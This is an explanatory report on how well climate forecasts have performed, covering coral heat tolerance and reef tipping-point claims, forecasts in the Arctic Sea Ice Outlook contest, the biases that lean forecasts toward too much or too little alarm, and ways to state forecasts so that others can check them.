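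Palau also provides some of the best evidence that corals can become more tolerant of heat. *Emergent increase in coral thermal tolerance reduces mass bleaching under climate change* (Lachs, Donner and colleagues, 2023) compared Palau's three largest marine heatwaves since 1985. Heat stress is in °C-weeks, and light in the standard units for sunlight available for photosynthesis.

| Year | Average heat stress | Highest heat stress | Light | What happened |
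|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 47 | Mass bleaching, catastrophic coral death |
| 2010 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 44 | Mass bleaching |
| 2017 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 44 | Little or no bleaching |

A fixed threshold cannot explain why the corals bleached in 2010 but not in 2017. The team therefore recalculated the heat stress 13 times, raising the threshold from 1988 onwards by between zero and 0.3 °C a decade, and compared each version with 237 survey records. The version with a rise of 0.1 °C a decade fitted best. It predicted the severity of bleaching correctly about two-thirds of the time, overestimated it in 15% of cases and underestimated it in 19%.

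The heat measure is very sensitive to the threshold. If the threshold rose by 0.1 °C a decade, it would be only 0.22 °C higher by 2010, but the average heat stress calculated for that year's heatwave would fall from 6.6 to 1.7 °C-weeks. Corals still bleached widely that year, so the case for rising tolerance depends a good deal on one mild event, in 2017. Differences in water quality or local temperature, which the study did not measure, may also help explain why that event was mild.

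The Palau study couldn't show how the corals became more tolerant. Heat-resistant corals may have survived and bred, or individual corals may have adjusted during their lives. A reef's average tolerance can also rise because its sensitive corals have died, as probably happened on the Great Barrier Reef after 2016. Bleaching then becomes milder, but the reef has lost much of its coral. This explanation is less likely in Palau, where the sensitive kinds had grown back.

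If heat tolerance stays at its present level, Lachs and colleagues project that Palau's reefs will have at least two severe heatwaves a decade by 2040 on every emissions path. If tolerance keeps rising by 0.1 °C a decade and emissions follow the Paris Agreement path, the share of reefs with heatwaves this frequent peaks at 50% in 2050 and falls to 25% by 2100. On higher-emissions paths, the same rise in tolerance only delays these frequent heatwaves by 10 to 20 years. The projections with rising tolerance assume a constant rate of adaptation and no upper limit to what corals can tolerate, and both assumptions are uncertain.

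A rate of 0.1 °C a decade is about half of what Frieler's adaptation case allowed, and half the lowest rate that Donner and colleagues thought reefs would need worldwide. If Palau is typical, the truth lies between Frieler's fixed threshold and the more optimistic adaptation case. Other evidence also suggests some room for adaptation. In one western Pacific population, the most tolerant corals withstood twice as much heat before bleaching as the least tolerant, which could delay yearly bleaching by up to 17 years. Mongabay's *Coral reefs could survive climate change but in altered state, study says* (2024) describes an experiment in Hawaii in which a team led by Jury kept eight common coral species in 40 tanks built to resemble natural reefs. Jury concluded that reefs would keep changing but that global collapse might be avoidable if warming stayed near the Paris targets and people reduced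 local damage.

### Why the models may be too mild

A threshold model records whether heat has passed a limit, but not by how much. That mattered little when most heatwaves only just passed 8 °C-weeks. But NOAA's scale now runs to 20, and on the highest emissions paths, heat stress in Palau would exceed 40 °C-weeks in some years. Some newer work accounts for more severe heat. *Restoration cannot be scaled up globally to save reefs*, for example, counts the years in which heat reaches 20 °C-weeks.

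Recovery time is another possible source of error. Frieler's model allows reefs five years to recover, which is too short for full recovery even among most fast-growing corals. If a second heatwave arrives after six years, the model counts the reef as healthy when it may still be missing much of its coral. Major disturbances now occur about every six years, so this error affects many reefs.

Most models also leave out other threats. Of the studies Klein and colleagues reviewed, 76% covered warming alone or with only one other pressure, and only two included coral disease. *Co-occurring anthropogenic stressors reduce the timeframe of environmental viability* concludes that reefs run out of suitable conditions sooner when several pressures act together. But that study also uses thresholds, and lists adaptation among the possible outcomes once conditions pass them.

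Seawater becomes more acidic as it absorbs carbon dioxide, which makes it harder for corals to build their skeletons. Acidification probably matters less than heat this century. Pearce-Kelly, Altieri and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for determining warm-water coral reef tipping points*, cite estimates that acidification alone would slow skeleton-building by 1% by 2100 on a low emissions path and 15% on the highest. Adding the direct effect of warming on coral growth raises the 15% to 33%. Skeleton-building would slow much more in sensitive corals such as *Acropora*.

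Even small coral losses can matter to a reef's structure, because sponges, sea urchins and acidic water constantly wear it away. Cornwall and Timmerman (2026) compared four possible futures in *The future remains bleak for corals—but not all reefs are doomed*. If heat tolerance kept pace with low to moderate emissions, the world would lose only about 36% of its corals. Without heat-tolerant corals, reefs would erode faster than they grew. Planting such corals could help, but only if people restored about half of the world's reefs, which the researchers consider unlikely.

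### The claim that reefs have passed a tipping point

In October 2025 the second Global Tipping Points report, by 160 scientists, stated that warm-water reefs were passing their tipping point. A system that passes its tipping point reorganises, often abruptly and sometimes irreversibly. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2025), the report found that extensive reefs would be lost unless global warming was reversed, though small refuges might survive. Tim Lenton, who led the report, told AFP that scientists were "almost certain" reefs had crossed the point (Dawn, *World's coral reefs crossing survival limit, experts warn*, 2025).

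McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, who wrote the reef chapter, were more guarded. Their *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (2025) puts the tipping point at 1.2 °C of warming, with a range of 1 to 1.5 °C. It estimates current warming at about 1.35 °C, but says that reefs are "already reaching" the point and that not everything is lost.

Warming had already passed 1.2 °C in 2023, but the previous report, published that year, made no such claim. McField and colleagues explained that they had since become more certain that warming would pass 1.5 °C, the top of the range, and that the fourth global bleaching event had been the most severe yet. This new evidence was mostly about heat, so it didn't show that reefs had lost the ability to recover.

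The 1.2 °C figure comes from a review of published research, not from observations of reefs collapsing at that temperature. In the paper endorsing it, Pearce-Kelly and colleagues also recommend choosing lower values as a precaution where knowledge is missing. That may be sensible for policy, but it makes forecasts more likely to predict collapse too early. An earlier synthesis put the threshold at 1.5 °C, mainly on the basis of heat-threshold models, so that estimate shares their weaknesses.

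Pearce-Kelly and colleagues also quote the IPCC's 2018 report, which says most evidence suggested that "coral-dominated ecosystems will be non-existent at this temperature or higher", meaning 1.2 °C of warming. Warming has passed that level, and the Great Barrier Reef still has about 30% coral cover. The statement was too alarming as a forecast of conditions at 1.2 °C, and could be right only as a forecast of what reefs will eventually become if the temperature stays there.

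In the comment *Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable*, Vogt-Vincent (2026) raises the main objection to the tipping-point claim: degree heating weeks use a fixed baseline, which leaves corals no room to adapt. Corals already survive heat that killed many of them half a century ago. In Vogt-Vincent's models, which include evolution, reefs could begin to recover after 2050 if warming stays within 2 °C. Vogt-Vincent still expects severe decline under current policies, with a worse outlook in the Atlantic than in the Indian and Pacific oceans. In the journal article of the same title, on which the comment is based, Vogt-Vincent, McManus and Toonen (2026) argue that overstating confidence damages trust in scientists and makes conservation less likely.

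Models that include evolution depend on how quickly each species can adapt, which nobody knows for most corals. Neither the forecast of recovery after 2050 nor the forecast of collapse can be tested yet.

### What would test the claim

Pearce-Kelly and colleagues define a reef as collapsed when living coral cover falls below about 10% and fails to recover for a decade. The Caribbean could be the first region to meet this definition. Average cover there was 9.5% in 2017, and losses since 2023 make it likely that surveys in 2027 will still find less than 10%.

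The earlier synthesis estimated that dramatic change would take about ten years outside the Caribbean. If reefs there passed the tipping point around 2025, coral cover should therefore be below 10% on most of them by about 2035, with no recovery by 2045. Lowering the world average from 25.8% to about 10% would take ten falls as large as the one between 2023 and 2024, with no regrowth in between. If average cover outside the Caribbean is still above 20% in 2035, after another decade of warming beyond 1.2 °C, a tipping point at that temperature will be hard to defend.

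Supporters of the claim could answer that the ocean responds slowly. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues estimate that most of the warming already committed by past emissions takes 25 to 50 years to appear, so reefs could be bound to collapse long before surveys show it. By that argument, nobody could refute the claim before about 2050.

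## Which kinds of forecast did better, and which way the errors lean

A fair comparison of forecasting methods requires a record of every forecast from a group of forecasters, with each one entered before anyone knows the result. Arctic scientists have kept such a record since 2008.

### The yearly sea-ice contest

The Sea Ice Outlook began after the record low of September 2007 surprised researchers. Each summer the organisers invite forecasts of the average Arctic sea-ice extent in the coming September, and they usually publish the entries in June, July and August. Wadhams's forecast for September 2015 was one of these entries. Some entrants use statistics, relating past Septembers to earlier conditions such as spring ice cover. Others run a computer model that starts from the current state of the ice. The rest rely on judgement, which the organisers call the heuristic method.

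Stroeve, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting September sea ice*, examined 309 forecasts from 2008 to 2013. The median forecast was close in 2008, 2010 and 2011, when the ice was near its long-term trend. In 2009 and 2012 the amount of ice was outside the range of every forecast, and in 2013 there was more ice than almost anyone had forecast.

The team found that the year affected forecast error more than the month or the method did. The median error was 0.23 million square kilometres in 2011, the best year, and 1.25 million in 2013, the worst. Statistical forecasts beat heuristic ones, which rely on judgement, by only 0.14 million. The gap was 0.20 million without the entries from the general public, and only this larger gap was statistically significant. Computer models were not significantly better than heuristic forecasts. August forecasts were not clearly better than June ones,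 although the forecasters had two more months of data.

The table gives median July forecasts and the observed September average, in millions of square kilometres. The 2025 forecasts come from Bhatt, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Sea Ice Outlook Monthly Report*.

| Year | Statistical forecasts | Computer models | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4.35 | 4.7 | 3.63 |
| 2013 | 3.9 | 4.35 | 5.35 |
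| 2025 | 4.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

In all three years the models forecast more ice than the statistical methods did, so they were more accurate than those methods when there was a lot of ice and less accurate when there was little. In 2024, however, the statistical forecasts tended to be higher.

As a group, the contestants did only slightly better than a straight line drawn through all the earlier Septembers. From 2008 to 2013 their typical error was 0.77 million square kilometres, against 0.80 million for the line, which gives them a score of 0.04 by the simple skill formula. Their score is 0.60 against a forecast that each September would match the average of all previous ones, which had an error of 1.91 million. Most of the contestants' skill therefore came from knowing that the ice was shrinking.

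Summer weather explains much of the rest. The ice had a similar extent in May 2012 and May 2013, but more of it was thin and newly formed in 2013, which suggested another year of heavy loss. That summer was 1 to 3 °C colder over the Arctic Ocean, however, and more than 1.7 million square kilometres of extra ice survived. Nobody can forecast such weather more than a week or two ahead, but better starting data might still help. In one set of model experiments with almost perfect knowledge of the initial conditions, the typical error in extreme years was about 0.5 million square kilometres, roughly half the contest's error in 2012.

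The contestants were also overconfident. Of the 31 forecasts from July 2012 and July 2013 that came with an uncertainty range, 24 had ranges that missed the observed value. Entrants defined their ranges differently, but even if every range had been meant to contain the result only half the time, about 15 should have done so, and only seven did. These two years were a harsh test because both were extreme, and one unusual summer throws off all the forecasts at once.

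### Later years of the contest

The contest's forecasts were more accurate after those years. From 2008 to 2022, the median June forecast had a typical error of 0.48 million square kilometres, slightly smaller than that of a benchmark that takes the trend line and adds part of the current departure from it. The July and August medians did not beat the benchmark.

ARCUS's *Outlook Report* for 2018 gives a July median forecast of 4.70 million square kilometres and an observed average of 4.71 million. The 2019 edition gives 4.28 million and 4.32 million. In 2020, according to ARCUS, the July median was 4.36 million, but the ice fell to 3.92 million.

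Since then the errors have gone both ways. The ice was near the low end of the forecasts in 2023, according to the Met Office's *Arctic and Antarctic end-of-season report* (2023). The next two editions put it close to the median in 2024 and near the top of the range in 2025. Three of the 22 forecasts made in July 2025 were for a new record low. For 2026, the Met Office's *Briefing on Arctic and Antarctic sea ice* (2026) gives a median June forecast of 4.83 million square kilometres on the European ice record, equivalent to 4.45 million on NSIDC's. The lowest daily extent that September was 4.60 million, so the monthly average must have been higher and the median forecast too low.

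Entries to the contest fell from 39 in July 2019 to 18 in June 2026, and in 2025 the organisers were looking for money to keep it going.

### Methods over longer periods

A seasonal contest mostly tests how well forecasters cope with one summer's weather. The ranking of methods changes with the length of the forecast.

About a decade ahead, Suckling and Smith found no significant advantage for climate models over a simple statistical one. Several decades ahead, the best evidence favours climate models, since most of the temperature projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked matched observations after correction for forcing. Nobody has collected extrapolations as systematically, so well-known failures, such as the forecast of an ice-free Arctic by 2016, show only that extrapolation can go badly wrong.

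In the contest, a trend line fitted to the whole satellite record and extended by one year was nearly as accurate as the specialists' combined forecasts. The forecast for 2016, by contrast, extended a dozen years of data by almost as many years.

Expert statements are the hardest to rank. Judgement did about as well as models in the contest, where everyone forecast the same quantity and the answer came within months. Forecasts that experts gave to newspapers met neither condition, and those for sea ice in the 2010s did poorly.

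### Forecasts made after a record year

A year usually sets a record because chance has added to the trend, and the chance part is unlikely to recur. The next year therefore tends to be closer to the trend, an effect that statisticians call regression to the mean:

expected ice next year = next year's trend value + correlation × this year's departure from the trend

The correlation measures how far one year's departure carries over to the next. For September ice it is only about 0.13. Suppose the trend value is 4.60 million square kilometres this year and 4.52 million next year, and that a record low of 3.60 million has just occurred, a departure of −1.00 million. The best forecast for next year is:

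4.52 + 0.13 × (−1.00) = 4.39 million square kilometres

A forecaster who starts from the record low and subtracts a year's trend gets 3.52 million square kilometres, which will be about 0.9 million too low on average. The mistake matters more in a long-range forecast, where it makes the predicted ice-free date about 12 years too early even if the forecaster has the rate of loss right. At a loss of 0.08 million a year, the ice would take 45 years to fall from the trend line to the ice-free threshold of 1 million, but only about 33 years from the record low.

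The contestants seem to have relied too heavily on the previous September's ice. From 2008 to 2022, their median forecast had a correlation of 0.86 with the previous September's ice but only 0.27 with the ice they were forecasting. After the record low of 2012, the median statistical forecast for 2013 was 0.3 million square kilometres above the record. The actual rise was six times as large, partly because a cool summer pushed the ice above its trend.

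Assuming a full return to the old trend can also be wrong, because the ice has never recovered to its pre-2007 levels. An average of several recent years is a safer starting point than either the record low or the old trend. Using such an average would also have improved De'ath and colleagues' forecast for the Great Barrier Reef in 2022.

### The case that scientists are too cautious

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to underestimate change because they value restraint, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They call this "erring on the side of least drama".

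Their examples come mainly from the IPCC's reports on physical science. The 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. The scientists who projected sea-level rise for the 2007 report assumed that the polar ice sheets' flow would not speed up further, because they did not trust the models of it. They projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. None of the IPCC's projections up to then had included the carbon that thawing permafrost could release, although frozen ground holds more than twice as much carbon as the air. Arctic summer ice had also shrunk faster than the models projected.

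Scientists might learn such caution from episodes like one in February 1992, when NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unusually warm, no hole formed, and newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf. A spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases on the subject "until we have a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole did form in 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than the figures in the IPCC's report.

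The sea-ice example only weakly supports this explanation. The forecasts came from computer models, and missing ice physics and natural variability explain their errors better than scientists' fear of ridicule does. Brysse and colleagues were also writing around the record low of 2012, when the models looked least accurate. The choices about ice sheets and permafrost are better evidence, because people decided what to leave out. However, several of the scientists responsible for the sea-level estimate said it was the best judgement possible with the information they had.

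Forecasts of global temperature show little sign of leaning either way. Brysse and colleagues note that the IPCC's 1990 report projected too much warming, but Hausfather and colleagues found that, before correcting for forcing, the misses were split almost evenly between too warm and too cool. Scientists' forecasts for coral reefs have often been too alarming, including peer-reviewed forecasts of yearly bleaching by 2020 and of very low coral cover by 2022.

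### Forecasts of catastrophe

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 forecasts of climate-related catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted catastrophe, according to the university's press release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). The 11 forecasts from before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years away. About 43% of the forecasts didn't mention uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, and other people in fewer than half of theirs.

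The perfect record of failure is less informative than it looks, because people can observe such forecasts only when they fail (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021, *Apocalypse now?*). The sample is also far from random. The forecasts in *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2019) are by "various public figures" and come from online sources and internet searches, which favour recent and widely repeated statements. The study shows that famous forecasts of doom have failed, but it cannot show how often climate forecasts in general are too alarming.

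The two studies are compatible because they cover different forecasters. Brysse and colleagues mostly looked at committees of scientists who had to agree on a text, while Rode and Fischbeck looked at individuals speaking in public, many of them without scientific training. The two tendencies may reinforce each other, because when cautious scientists hedge or say nothing, the dates that get quoted come from bolder people.

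However, alarmist forecasts did not come only from laypeople. The biologist Paul Ehrlich appears more than once on Rode and Fischbeck's list, and scientists published the reef forecasts that failed. What a forecast is about may be a better guide to its accuracy than who made it. Fischbeck says that errors often start when a forecaster moves from predicting a climate event to predicting its consequences. Several reef forecasts went wrong at this step, when they moved from predicting hot water to predicting coral death.

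### How the earliest date becomes the headline

Climate modellers publish a range of dates. The earliest is the most newsworthy, but it is also the least stable because it depends on how many times they ran the model.

Suppose the first ice-free September in a model's runs comes in 2050 on average, with a standard deviation of eight years. If the dates follow a bell curve, the earliest of ten runs will typically be about 2038, and the earliest of 100 runs about 2030. The extra runs bring the earliest date forward by eight years, but the average forecast is still 2050. This is partly why Heuzé and Jahn's 366 runs could lead to headlines about an ice-free day only three years away.

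Forecast dates often reach readers without their qualifications. If the year passes without the forecast event, readers count the forecast as a failure, even though nearly all the model runs were consistent with what happened.

Rode and Fischbeck found some evidence for this kind of selection. Catastrophe forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had fewer search results than those that didn't. They suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than science. Search results are a crude measure of media coverage, and fame may explain part of the difference, since celebrities attract more coverage than scientists and also hedge less.

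### Stating a forecast that others can check

Rode and Fischbeck advise scientists to make smaller forecasts, for nearer dates, of more kinds of climate variable and at regular intervals, so that people can learn how far to trust them. The Met Office's August 2026 briefing is a good example for sea ice. Only weeks ahead, it forecast that September extent would very likely be between 3.99 and 5.68 million square kilometres. Two statistical methods gave narrower ranges of 3.98 to 5.45 million and 4.05 to 5.39 million. NSIDC's minimum of 4.60 million corresponds to about 5 million on the record the Met Office uses, so the result was almost certainly inside all three ranges. But the widest range was easy to get right because it contained every September extent since 2007.

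A forecast for a distant date can follow the same pattern. An imaginary example might read: "If carbon dioxide emissions stay between 35 and 45 billion tonnes a year, there is an 80% chance that NSIDC's September extent will average between 3.6 and 4.7 million square kilometres over 2031 to 2035." The condition is numerical, unlike De'ath's proviso about disturbance. The forecast also includes a probability, a range, a date soon enough to check and the record to check it against. Averaging over five years reduces the effect of a single summer's weather.

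A stated probability also lets others score the forecaster. The usual measure is the Brier score, in which lower is better:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

A forecaster who gives a 75% chance to an event that does not happen scores 0.56, and one who gives it 10% scores 0.01. One score means little, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Over dozens of forecasts, a low average shows that the forecaster tends to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

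Accurate short-range forecasts do not guarantee accurate long-range ones. A team might forecast next September's sea ice well because it understands summer weather, yet misjudge how the ice responds to decades of warming. The best near-term tests of a long-range forecast are therefore predictions about the steps it depends on. For reefs, these include how hot the water will get in the next El Niño, how much coral will die at that heat and how quickly the survivors will grow back.
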